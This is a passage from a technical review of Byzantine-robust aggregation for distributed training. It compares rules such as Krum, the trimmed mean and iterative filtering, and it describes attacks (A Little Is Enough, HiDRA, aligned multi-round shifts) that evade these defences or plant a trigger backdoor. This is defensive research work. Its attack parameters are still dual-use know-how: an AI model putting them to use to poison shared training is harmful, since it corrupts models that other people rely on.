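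(n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))²

This is probably loose. With f = 0, MultiKrum averages everyone and makes no error, yet the formula gives 1.

MultiKrum's lower bound, 4f/(n − 2f), holds when fewer than a third of the contributors are malicious. For example, two honest contributors send −1, six send 0, and two attackers send slightly less than 1. The attackers' values are slightly closer to 0 than the honest outliers at −1, so MultiKrum drops the outliers. It returns nearly 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. By replacing honest values on one side with malicious ones on the other, the attackers double the unavoidable error given by the universal bound, which quadruples κ*.

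Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, which is true when error is measured against the variance of the honest vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already bounded the error of a close variant for all f below n/2, but relative to the largest distance between two honest vectors.

A further difference appears when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 1,001 contributors, the trimmed mean's κ* is 0.001. The coordinate-wise median's is still 1, because the honest contributors may be split evenly between −1 and 1, and a single extra vote then decides which side the median falls on. The geometric median and Krum have the same weakness. Nearest-neighbour mixing was designed to remove it: Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a coefficient of κ into at most

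8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

With one attacker among 1,001 contributors, this reduces the coordinate-wise median's coefficient from 1 to at most 0.016. With two attackers among ten, the formula's leading factor is 2, so it does not guarantee an improvement for any rule. For the coordinate-wise median in a large group, the formula guarantees an improvement only when fewer than about one contributor in sixteen is malicious.

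Mixing helps much more in practice than this bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognize digits with 17 contributors, four of them malicious, and gave the honest contributors very uneven selections of digits. The table shows the accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
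| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

These figures are the best accuracy at any point in 800 steps, so they somewhat overstate how well every rule performed. The trimmed mean still lost most of its accuracy, even though its κ* for this setup is 4/9, the lowest possible. A low coefficient guarantees only that the error is small compared with the differences between honest contributors, which were very large here. The coefficient also describes each rule's worst case, which the five attacks may not have produced.

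The definition uses total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all parameters, so even a low κ* can permit a large error in a network with billions of parameters. Iterative filtering methods require more computation but are designed to meet a stricter standard, based on the variance in the single direction in which honest contributions vary most.

### From the mean to training

In repeated aggregation, a bound on the error of each average also limits the damage to training. Allouah and colleagues assume the honest contributors' average loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters do. They also assume the total variance of the honest gradients never exceeds a constant G². Every contributor computes its gradient on all of its data, and the combiner uses a learning rate of 1/L.

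Let g be the true average of the honest gradients at some step and e the error in the combiner's estimate of it. Smoothness then gives

new loss ≤ old loss − (‖g‖² − ‖e‖²) / 2L

The robustness of the rule guarantees that ‖e‖² is at most κG². The loss therefore keeps falling as long as the squared length of the true gradient is greater than κG². Below that level, attackers can cancel the progress. After T steps, the combiner outputs the model at which its estimated gradient was shortest, and the theorem says that at this model

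‖true gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T

More training shrinks the second term but not the first, which is proportional to κ. With two attackers among ten, the first term is 1.3G² for the trimmed mean, using the exact coefficient, and about 18G² for MultiKrum and 31G² for Krum, using upper bounds. If the gradient's squared norm is already below the first term when training starts, the theorem does not guarantee that training will reduce it.

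The dependence on G² is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that no learning algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient smaller than the order of (f/n)G². If all honest contributors have the same data, G is zero and the first term disappears.

Real training uses random batches, which add noise. When contributors send running averages of their gradients (momentum), Allouah and colleagues prove a similar result for the expected squared gradient, with a permanent term of 36κG² and a noise term that shrinks as 1/√T. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, extend the theory to losses whose gradient may change faster where the loss is steeper. They also find a permanent error proportional to κ, but they define κ with unsquared distances, so their values are not comparable with those above.

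The original guarantee for Krum was weaker. Blanchard and colleagues required the rule's average output to point roughly the same way as the true gradient, and could prove this only where the gradient was long enough compared with the noise. With ten contributors, two of them attackers, the gradient's length must be at least six times the total standard deviation of an honest estimate. Gradients shrink as training succeeds, so the condition tends to fail towards the end.

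Yin and colleagues asked a different question: how close does training get to the best parameters when each contributor has s examples from the same source? For strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, they show that no method can beat an error of the order of

ε/√s + 1/√(ns)

apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. The second term is ordinary sampling error from ns examples, and the first is the attackers' contribution. Gradient descent with the trimmed mean reaches this limit. The coordinate-wise median adds a term of order 1/s, which matters only when contributors have few examples each. Attackers do less damage as s grows because honest contributors with more data agree more closely.

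One of their results is close to model merging. Each contributor trains to completion alone, and the combiner then takes the coordinate-wise median of the finished parameters once. For quadratic losses, this achieves the same order of error as taking the median in each of many training rounds. But the proof assumes that the loss is convex and that the contributors' data come from the same distribution, and neither assumption holds when merging specialist neural networks.

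### Learning and averaging are equally hard

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, proved that two tasks for a group of computers, or nodes, without a trusted server are equivalent, so a solution to either one gives a solution to the other. In averaging agreement, each honest node starts with a vector, and all honest nodes must end up with nearly the same vector. Its distance from the mean of the honest starting vectors may be at most C times the largest distance between any two of them. In collaborative learning, the honest nodes must end up with nearly the same parameters, at a point where the gradient of the average honest loss is at most about C times the largest difference between honest gradients.

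A method for averaging agreement can be turned into a method for learning. In each step, the nodes use it once to combine their gradients and again to bring their parameters closer together. A robust learning method can also be used to average vectors. Each node j sets its loss to ‖θ − xⱼ‖², the squared distance from the parameters θ to its vector xⱼ. The average of these losses is lowest at the mean of the vectors, so minimizing it robustly gives a robust mean. Both conversions preserve C almost exactly, and the equivalence also holds with a trusted server.

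This result means that any limit on robust averaging is also a limit on robust learning, which a better training procedure cannot avoid. However, the limit applies to methods that must work for every smooth loss, and the proof uses a very simple loss. A method that exploits specific properties of a task, or that tests models on trusted data, could do better.

### Learning without a server

Without a server, each node has to apply a rule itself, and malicious nodes can send different vectors to different neighbours. Messages may also arrive late. A node can't wait for all n messages, because the f malicious nodes may never send theirs, so it has to proceed after n − f. The missing f messages may be from slow honest nodes, and f of those that arrived may be from malicious ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that averaging agreement is then impossible unless fewer than a third of the nodes are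 malicious. Their version of the trimmed mean reaches this limit by ensuring that every malicious node sends the same vector to everyone. If messages arrive on time, it tolerates any fraction of malicious nodes below one half.

This protection slowed training by somewhat more than a factor of ten in tests. In a faster method, each node drops f of the vectors it has received, chosen so that the remaining vectors are as close together as possible, and averages them. This slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when nodes had similar data, and by almost three times as much when they did not. However, the method needs n ≥ 6f + 1 when messages can arrive late, and the search for the closest group becomes very slow for large n.

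Older agreement methods required the result to lie within the convex hull of the honest vectors, the region they enclose. This takes at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes, where d is the number of parameters and f is the number of attackers. A digit-reading network with 199,210 parameters would need at least 199,213 nodes to tolerate one attacker. Requiring only that the result be near the honest mean removes this dependence on d.

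Rules that work well on a server can fail when each node does its own aggregation. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) shows that nodes do not necessarily converge to a common answer if they directly apply the geometric median to the vectors they receive.

In many networks each node talks to only a few others. The standard method for these is gossip, in which node i repeatedly moves towards its neighbours:

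xᵢ ← xᵢ − η Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between nodes i and j, and η is the step size. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, replace the sum of the differences with a robust version. Their preferred rule, CS₊, shortens the longest differences before adding them up.

The number of attackers that gossip can withstand depends on the shape of the network. Let b be the largest total weight of malicious neighbours that any honest node has. Let μ₂ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, which is small when only a few links hold that part together. Gaucher and colleagues prove that if 2b ≥ μ₂, no method can guarantee an improvement on all networks with those values of b and μ₂. CS₊ guarantees an improvement if 4b < μ₂.

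If ten honest nodes are all linked to each other with weight 1, μ₂ is 10. No method can then guarantee robustness to five attackers linked to everyone, because they make up one third of the nodes, which is the familiar limit. CS₊ withstands two, and in general it tolerates just under one fifth of nodes being malicious in a fully connected network. If the ten honest nodes form a ring instead, μ₂ is only 0.38, and the theory provides no guarantee against even one malicious neighbour. Particular networks may do better than these two numbers suggest. But Gaucher and colleagues built an attack that exploits weak connectivity by pushing apart the two most loosely connected halves of the network, and it disrupted three earlier methods more than the existing attacks they compared it with did.

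Gossip also needs several steps to bring nodes to agreement, and attackers can add bias in each, whereas a server gives everyone the same result in one step. With ten honest nodes and one attacker, all linked to each other, a single step of CS₊ is guaranteed to reduce the average squared distance from the original honest mean to at most 40% of its starting value. If the nodes continue until they agree completely, the bound on that squared distance rises to about three times the starting value.

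## Small biased contributions repeated over many rounds

The error bounds for aggregation rules apply to a single round, but training takes thousands of rounds. Attackers can therefore stay within the bound and still do great damage by pushing the model in the same direction every round. The sum of random errors grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, while the effect of a steady bias grows linearly. Over 10,000 rounds, a bias one tenth the size of each round's random error has ten times the total effect.

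If the honest updates to a single parameter average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1, each update is mostly noise. If the server uses the median and a fifth of the contributors are malicious, they can bias the median by up to 0.32 standard deviations, or 0.032, which turns an update of +0.01 into −0.022. The parameter then moves in the wrong direction at about twice the intended speed. To do this, the attackers only have to send values below −0.022, as 37% of the honest contributors do by chance.

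How far the parameter drifts depends on how sharply the loss curves. If the loss is (θ − 3)², the honest gradient grows as θ moves away from 3 and cancels a bias of 0.032 once θ is off by 0.016. If the loss is a thousand times flatter, θ drifts by 16 before the two cancel. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) proves more generally that, for strongly convex losses, the final loss exceeds its minimum by at most about κG²/μ, where κ is the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient, G² caps the total variance of the honest gradients and μ is the smallest curvature. The error therefore stays bounded however many rounds the bias is repeated, but the bound grows without limit as μ approaches zero.

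### The first clear demonstration

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed that small shifts of this kind could defeat the robust rules of the time. They divided the training data at random among 51 contributors, who trained small networks on two tasks, recognizing digits and sorting small colour photographs into ten classes. The attackers shifted many parameters, each by at most 1.5 standard deviations of the honest updates. They did not need to see anyone else's updates, because all the data came from the same source and they could estimate the honest mean and spread from their own machines.

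The photograph classifier reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The table shows the results when 20% of the contributors shifted every parameter by one standard deviation.

| Rule | Share of accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The plain mean did best because it dilutes the attackers' shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, while the robust rules magnify it. The trimmed mean in this experiment averages the n − 2f values nearest the median. With normally distributed data and many contributors, it keeps every attacker's value and discards half the honest ones, so the attackers make up a third of the average and move it by 0.51 standard deviations. Similarly, 12 attackers among 51 contributors can take 12 of the 27 places on Bulyan's shortlist.

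Krum fails because models have so many parameters. Each honest vector is far from the mean in many entries, so honest vectors are far from one another. A malicious vector that differs from the mean by at most one standard deviation in every entry is at least as close to the honest vectors as they are to each other, so Krum may well select it. Even with 5% malicious contributors, the model trained with Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

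None of this makes the plain mean a defence, because one attacker who sends an enormous vector can still set it to anything.

The same approach can plant a backdoor. In a second experiment, 24% of the contributors trained the photograph classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of the image, while staying within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. The attack success rate was 81% under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but 7% under the plain mean. Accuracy on clean images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points under the three robust rules. With the digit classifier, the backdoor worked almost every time under those rules and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. A stronger version of the attack also succeeded every time against the plain mean.

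When Baruch and colleagues shifted every contributor's parameters by 1.5 standard deviations, with no defence, the photograph classifier's accuracy fell to 17.5%, but the digit classifier still reached 77.8%. They attribute the difference to honest contributors soon agreeing on a direction in the easier digit task, which leaves attackers less room.

### Searching for the worst contribution

Baruch and colleagues used a general formula based on the normal distribution to set the size of their shift. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023), in *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, instead looked for the peak of each rule's sensitivity curve, which gives the most harmful value for that rule. In simulations with 32 contributors, a rule usually did worst against the attack tailored to it.

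In December 2024, Schroth and colleagues extended the method to rules that compare whole vectors, and to more than one round. If an attack shifts the result by s₁ in one round and s₂ in the next, the combined shift satisfies

‖s₁ + s₂‖² = ‖s₁‖² + ‖s₂‖² + 2‖s₁‖‖s₂‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two. Two shifts of length 1 add up to 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 at right angles and nothing if they are opposed. The attack therefore looks for the largest shift that stays closely aligned with the previous one.

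The experiments used 30 contributors without a server, on a small regression problem and digit recognition. Two of the rules that failed were Huber's estimator, applied to each parameter separately, and iterative outlier scissor, which repeatedly discards the vector furthest from the average. The aligned attack hurt both more than enormous values or the attack from *A Little Is Enough* did, and with Huber's estimator it reduced digit recognition to random guessing. Iterative outlier scissor failed even though it was given the exact number of attackers.

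The direction attackers chose also mattered with median aggregation. Attackers who sent enormous values in a new random direction each round did the least damage. Attackers who always pushed against the honest update slowed training when there were few of them and stopped it when there were more.

Choosing an aggregation rule at random each round, so that attackers cannot prepare for it, gives only limited protection. The mixture's sensitivity curve is the average of the individual rules' curves, so one weak rule makes the whole mixture more vulnerable.

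Self-centred clipping came closest to withstanding the attacks. Under this rule, each node trusts its own model and pulls any neighbour's model that is too far from it to within a threshold distance. The most harmful vector changes direction from round to round, so attackers can't maximize size and alignment together. Schroth and colleagues leave open what the best attack on the rule is. Enormous values still did considerable damage when the threshold adapted to the submissions.

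These simulations somewhat favour the attackers. The trimmed mean removed only about 7% of the values at each end, so its guarantee did not hold when attackers made up more than that share of contributors. Honest contributors also sent the result of a single noisy gradient step.

### Why a rule needs a memory

Suppose that in every round 20 of 100 contributors send 0.5 and the other 80 send 0. If everyone is honest and a different 20 happen to draw the high value each time, the true mean is 0.1. If the same 20 attackers send 0.5 every time, the true mean is 0. A rule that uses only the current round's values gets the same input in both cases, so in one of them it is off by at least 0.05 every round. A server that records who sent each value can quickly tell the two cases apart.

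In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that this weakness affects every method that ignores which contributor sent which vector. On some strongly convex problems, such a method's error remains at least on the order of εσ²/μ however long training lasts, where ε is the malicious fraction, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and μ is the strong convexity constant. The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

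They also found that some rules are biased even without attackers. If honest values are skewed, the median differs from the mean in the same direction every round. In one test, 16 honest contributors trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. The median and the geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because they kept treating gradients from the rare digits as outliers.

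### Worker momentum

The simplest way to use history is for each contributor to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

Here g is the new gradient and β sets how slowly the average forgets. Averaging leaves a steady signal unchanged but reduces independent noise by a factor of √((1 − β)/(1 + β)). Attackers have to hide within the honest spread, so when it shrinks, the bias they can cause shrinks with it. In the example with a fifth of contributors malicious, the median gives:

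| β | Honest standard deviation | Maximum bias | Update under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | 0.100 | 0.032 | −0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.007 | +0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.002 | +0.008 |

With β = 0.9, the parameter moves in the right direction at about a quarter of its honest speed.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule removes the permanent error. The average squared gradient falls roughly as √(σ²(1/n + ε)/T) over T rounds. If 5 of 25 contributors are malicious, 1/n + ε is six times its value without attackers, so training needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy, ignoring constants.

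Experiments support the theory. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* reports more than 7,500 training runs on image classifiers. Without momentum, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* could badly damage training even under robust aggregation rules. With momentum at β = 0.99 and five malicious contributors, the robust rules came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

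A larger momentum coefficient β brings honest contributors' updates closer together, but it also gives more weight to gradients computed at old parameter values. This can move all of their updates further from the current gradient, so the best β depends on the learning rate.

The proof also assumes that honest contributors draw their data from the same source and that the malicious contributors stay the same throughout. If attackers can keep changing places or returning under new names, the lower bound for memoryless rules applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is awkward when anyone can join the training run. When training uses millions of phones, the server picks only a random fraction of them each round, so a typical phone probably takes part too rarely to build up a useful average. The server cannot do the averaging instead,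 because the median of the updates already contains the bias of 0.032, and smoothing leaves a steady bias unchanged.

### Clipping around the previous update

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed centred clipping, which uses history on the server. The server starts from the previous round's combined update v, pulls any submission further than τ from v back to that distance, and averages:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

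Suppose v is 1.0, τ is 0.2, the honest submissions are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker submits 1000. The rule counts the 1000 as 1.2 and returns 1.033, which is slightly closer to the honest mean of 1.0 than the median, 1.05. It also takes as little computation as a plain average.

When Karimireddy and colleagues tested rules with 25 contributors training on photographs, centred clipping with momentum was usually the best, and under the small-bias attacks it did nearly as well as training without attackers. The proven guarantee is much weaker. It covers at most 10% malicious contributors, and at that level it allows an error up to 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimize these constants. The rule also needs a good starting point and a τ that matches the noise in honest contributions, and the server does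 not know how large that noise is.

Attackers can also use the reference point, since they can work out the previous update from the models the server broadcasts. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) showed that attackers with this knowledge can get around the clipping and reduce accuracy by up to 33%. The paper also proposed a stronger version of the clipping that needs a similar amount of computation.

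Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, clip by length instead, before a robust rule combines the vectors. A fixed limit breaks the rule's guarantee, because if all honest vectors are identical and longer than the limit, the result is too short. Their method sets the limit from the submissions, shortening the k longest vectors to the length of the next longest. For f attackers among n contributors, k is 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down, so with two attackers among ten, it shortens three vectors. This can at most triple the bound on κ, but ensures that the combined vector is never longer than the longest honest one.

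The gains were large when contributors had very different data. The table gives accuracy on photographs with one attacker among 17 contributors, under the most damaging of five attacks. Both rules also used nearest-neighbour mixing.

| Rule and data | No clipping | Adaptive clipping | No attackers, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, uneven data | 51.6% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Geometric median, uneven data | 41.2% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
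| Trimmed mean, very uneven data | 40.7% | 60.5% | 70% |
| Geometric median, very uneven data | 16.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

Adaptive clipping requires a correct upper bound f on the number of attackers, and its improved guarantee requires honest gradients to be small at the start of training. In experiments on digit images, the benefit disappeared when Allouah and colleagues multiplied the starting parameters by five, but that change also ruined training without attackers. Clipping by length also doesn't single out a small steady bias, because a vector that is off by a fraction of a standard deviation in each entry is about as long as an honest one.

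### Differences that do not average out

Momentum works by averaging out noise that changes from round to round. But if one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, their gradients differ in much the same way every round, and a running average preserves that difference. If half of the honest variance in the example comes from such lasting differences, momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation only from 0.1 to 0.073. The median's maximum bias is still 0.023, more than twice the honest update, so attackers can reverse the update's direction.

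*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) reports experiments with 17 contributors, four of them malicious. Momentum reduced the error due to noise, but with uneven data a gap remained between the robust methods and an average of the honest contributors alone. In the error bound in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), stronger momentum likewise shrinks the noise terms but not the term for lasting differences.

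Clipping cannot remove these differences either. A threshold large enough to leave honest contributions intact lets attackers deviate just as far, and a smaller one clips the honest contributions that differ most. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) therefore recommends averaging submissions in small groups before applying the robust rule, as nearest-neighbour mixing does.

### A single merge

In a one-time merge, the bias cannot build up. If a fifth of a large group is malicious, they can shift the median for each parameter by at most 0.32 standard deviations. In the training example, by contrast, 1,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.1 can move a parameter by 3.2, or 32 standard deviations, if the loss is flat.

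This comparison makes merging look more robust than it is, however, because the standard deviation now measures the differences between finished models, which can be far larger than the noise in one gradient. A malicious contributor can also privately accumulate thousands of training steps in a harmful direction before submitting anything. Momentum does not help because each contributor submits only once. Centred clipping has no previous update to use as a reference, but it can use the base model instead, which amounts to limiting the length of each task vector.

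Repeated training can also recover from the shift if the attackers leave. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the loss (θ − 3)², each honest round removes a fifth of the remaining error, so about 1% is left after 20 rounds. No honest rounds follow a merge, so the whole shift stays in the model that people download.

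## Why the error can grow with the number of parameters

Attackers rarely need to stop at one parameter. If they shift each of a model's d parameters by the same small amount b, Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of the total shift:

√(b² + b² + … + b²) = b√d

When a tenth of the contributors are malicious, they can shift the median of each parameter by up to 0.14 standard deviations of the honest contributors' values. Measured as Euclidean distance, the combined shift can reach 62 standard deviations over the 199,210 parameters of a small digit-reading network, and about 37,000 over the 72 billion parameters of Covenant-72B.

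Honest deviations add up across parameters in the same way, so a typical honest vector is about √d standard deviations from the honest mean. The attack moves the result only 14% as far. But honest deviations have random signs and mostly cancel along any direction fixed in advance, so an honest vector typically deviates by only about one standard deviation in that direction. Attackers can choose the sign of every shift so that all of them push the same way. In the small network, this lets them move the result by 62 standard deviations in a direction where honest contributors differ by about one.

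Direction matters because a small change to the parameters alters the loss by roughly the gradient's length times the component of the change along the gradient. A long shift in the direction of the gradient can therefore ruin the model, even though a random shift of the same length may do little harm.

### Two meanings of "dimension-independent"

The robustness coefficient κ* contains no d, but it multiplies the total variance of the honest vectors, which usually grows with d.

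The alternative is the largest-direction variance, which is the greatest variance the honest vectors have when projected onto any one line. It equals the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, a d × d table of how each pair of parameters varies together.

Suppose a fifth of a very large group of contributors is malicious, and a million parameters vary independently among the honest ones, each with variance 1. The trimmed mean's κ* is then 1/3. The table compares the trimmed mean's error bound with that of a rule that has the same coefficient on the other measure.

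| Yardstick | Variance | Standard deviation | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 577 |
| Largest-direction variance | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, call an aggregation rule strong if its error bound does not grow with the number of parameters, d, and weak if it does. They class the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median as weak. If ε is the fraction of malicious contributors, the error of these rules can be up to the order of √(εd) times the standard deviation of the honest contributions in the direction where they vary most. Strong rules reduce this to the order of √ε times the same standard deviation. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast for learning without a server.

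The trimmed mean has the lowest possible κ* but is still a weak rule. The proof that no rule can beat f/(n − 2f) uses an example with one parameter, where the total variance and the largest-direction variance are equal, so it doesn't show how well a rule copes with variance spread over many directions. Gaucher and colleagues make this point and extend their training theory to strong rules, for which the permanent error depends on the largest-direction variance of the honest gradients instead of the total. They also cite a 2025 rule whose coefficient on this stricter measure is of the order of f/(n − 2f).

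### Why limiting the variance limits the bias

Strong rules rely on the fact that attackers can't move the mean far without increasing the variance in some direction. Suppose the malicious fraction is ε and the malicious vectors' mean lies a distance D from the honest mean. The overall mean then moves by εD. Along the line between the two groups, their separation alone adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)D². If the variance is at most V in every direction, it follows that

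bias = εD ≤ √(εV / (1 − ε))

With a fifth of contributors malicious, the bias is at most half of √V, however many parameters there are.

An attack on every parameter at once is therefore conspicuous. In the million-parameter example, attackers who shift each parameter by one standard deviation look ordinary in any one parameter. But overall they lie 1,000 standard deviations from the honest mean, and they raise the variance in the direction of the shift from about 1 to about 160,000.

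### Iterative filtering, step by step

Iterative filtering searches for such a direction and removes the vectors that cause the excess variance. The version that Choudhary and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Give every submission the same weight.
2. Calculate the weighted mean and find the direction of greatest variance around it.
3. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, stop and return the weighted mean.
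4. Otherwise, measure each submission's squared distance from the mean along that direction. Reduce its weight in proportion, so that the most distant submission drops to zero.
5. Go back to step 2. Each pass eliminates at least one submission, and the rule allows at most 2εn passes.

Suppose eight honest contributors send vectors with two entries. Two contributors send each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the mean is (0, 0) and the variance is 1 in every direction. Two attackers send (4, 4), which moves the plain mean to (0.8, 0.8) and raises the greatest variance to 5.92, along the diagonal through (1, 1). This exceeds a threshold that experimenters have used, √20 (about 4.5) times the honest variance, so the filter acts. It cuts the attackers' weight to zero, but it also cuts the weight of the two honest vectors at (−1, −1) to 0.68, because the attackers had pulled the mean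 away from them. The new mean is (0.09, 0.09), and the filter stops because the greatest variance is now 1.05, below the threshold.

If the attackers had sent (3, 3) instead, the greatest variance would have been 3.68. The filter would have stopped immediately and returned (0.6, 0.6), which has an error of 0.85 honest standard deviations. A lower threshold would catch this attack but would also discard more honest vectors.

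The threshold is the method's most awkward requirement, because setting it requires knowing roughly how much honest vectors vary without knowing which vectors are honest. A rule in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) avoids this by checking every group of n − f submissions and averaging the group whose variance in its most variable direction is smallest. This is practical for a merge of ten models, where leaving out two gives only 45 groups, but leaving out 20 of 100 contributors gives about 5 × 10²⁰ groups, which is too many to check.

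Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, search over contributors' weights instead of groups. They cap each weight at 1/(n − k), where k is slightly more than the number of attackers, and adjust the weights step by step to reduce the variance in the direction where it is largest. Each step calculates that direction only once. The guarantee holds only when k/n is below one third, and their simulations showed the same limit. They also cite a proof that above one third, such a search can settle arbitrarily far from the best weights.

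The smallest achievable error depends on how often honest vectors take extreme values. If we assume only that their variance is finite, the unavoidable error is on the order of √ε, or 0.1 when 1% of contributors are malicious. If the fourth powers of the honest deviations also have a finite average, the error falls to the order of ε^(3/4), or 0.03. But Oliveira and colleagues can reach the lower figure only if they know the covariance matrix or if the honest variance is equal in every direction. They cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better than √ε in other cases, which very likely include neural networks.

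### HiDRA: an attack on the shortcut

The standard way to find the widest direction is to calculate the eigenvectors of the d × d covariance matrix, which takes on the order of d³ operations. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic scaling, a million parameters would take almost five years, and the filter may need to find a new direction in every pass. Other strong rules are no easier to compute. Finding the Tukey median is NP-hard, and a method based on sums of squares became impractical beyond about ten dimensions.

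Existing implementations therefore cut each vector into chunks of 1,000 parameters, filtered each chunk separately and joined the results. HiDRA, an attack by Choudhary and colleagues, exploits this with malicious vectors that keep the variance within each chunk just below the threshold. The filter then removes nothing, and each chunk gets nearly the largest bias the rule permits. The chunks' biases add up in the same way as those of single parameters. A network with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks, so its total bias is √1,700 ≈ 41 times that of one chunk, and the total grows as √d.

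Choudhary and colleagues tested the HiDRA attack on image classifiers trained by 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious, whose data all came from the same source. In several cases it reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%. With chunked filtering, a digit classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, and that of a classifier of small colour photographs fell by 62 percentage points. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than five points in the same setting. When the attackers could see only their own honest updates, HiDRA still lowered accuracy by 86 points on digits and 26 on the photographs. On pictures of clothing, five attackers among 100 contributors were enough to lower accuracy by more than 70 points.

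HiDRA doesn't contradict the theory of strong rules, because the theory doesn't cover filtering in chunks. But Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational obstacle is fundamental. They construct a family of inputs for which any fast strong rule could also be used to find the widest direction quickly.

This obstacle is much smaller when there are few contributors. Filtering needs only the variance along the widest direction and each submission's position on it, and both can be calculated from the n × n table of inner products between submissions. Building this table takes about n²d operations, as Krum does. For 100 contributors and 1.7 million parameters, that is 17 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor finishes in well under a second. Choudhary and colleagues themselves note that approximate methods take about n²d steps. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness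 and contamination* (2026) includes a filter that works directly on the n × n table when there are fewer data points than dimensions. Chunks were therefore unnecessary in the 100-contributor experiments.

### RandEigen: filtering whole vectors

In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) responded to HiDRA with RandEigen, a filter that does not split vectors and needs no preset threshold. Aashish Kolluri and Prateek Saxena worked on both HiDRA and RandEigen.

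RandEigen first multiplies every submission by the same random matrix, which produces vectors with far fewer entries but nearly preserves the distances between them. The number of entries grows only with the logarithm of d, the number of parameters. It is about 1,250 for a network with 262,144 parameters and would be about 2,070 for one with a billion. RandEigen then uses repeated multiplication to find the direction in which the shortened vectors vary most, and removes submissions at random, with a probability proportional to their distance from the mean along that direction. It repeats these two steps until the greatest variance stops changing, too few submissions remain, or it has made 2εn passes. Finally, it averages the original versions of the remaining submissions.

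RandEigen runs in time nearly proportional to nd, the size of the input. In the image experiments it took about 2.4 seconds per round, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for chunked filtering and under 0.01 seconds for a plain mean. Lee and colleagues present it as the first strong rule this fast, but Oliveira and colleagues say that an earlier method by Dong, Hopkins and Li also runs in near-linear time.

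RandEigen's random matrix is dense, and Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, consider such matrices impractical for modern networks because storing and applying them takes too much memory and computation. For a billion parameters, RandEigen's matrix would have about two trillion entries. They recommend structured or sparse matrices, or a separate small matrix for each layer, although their strongest guarantee requires extra conditions for these. When there are fewer contributors than shortened dimensions, the exact n × n table is simpler. For 100 contributors, it takes about a twelfth as many multiplications as the random matrix.

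The guarantee covers malicious fractions below 1/12, so tolerating even one attacker takes at least 13 contributors. It limits the expected bias to

√20 · (2/ε + 2)

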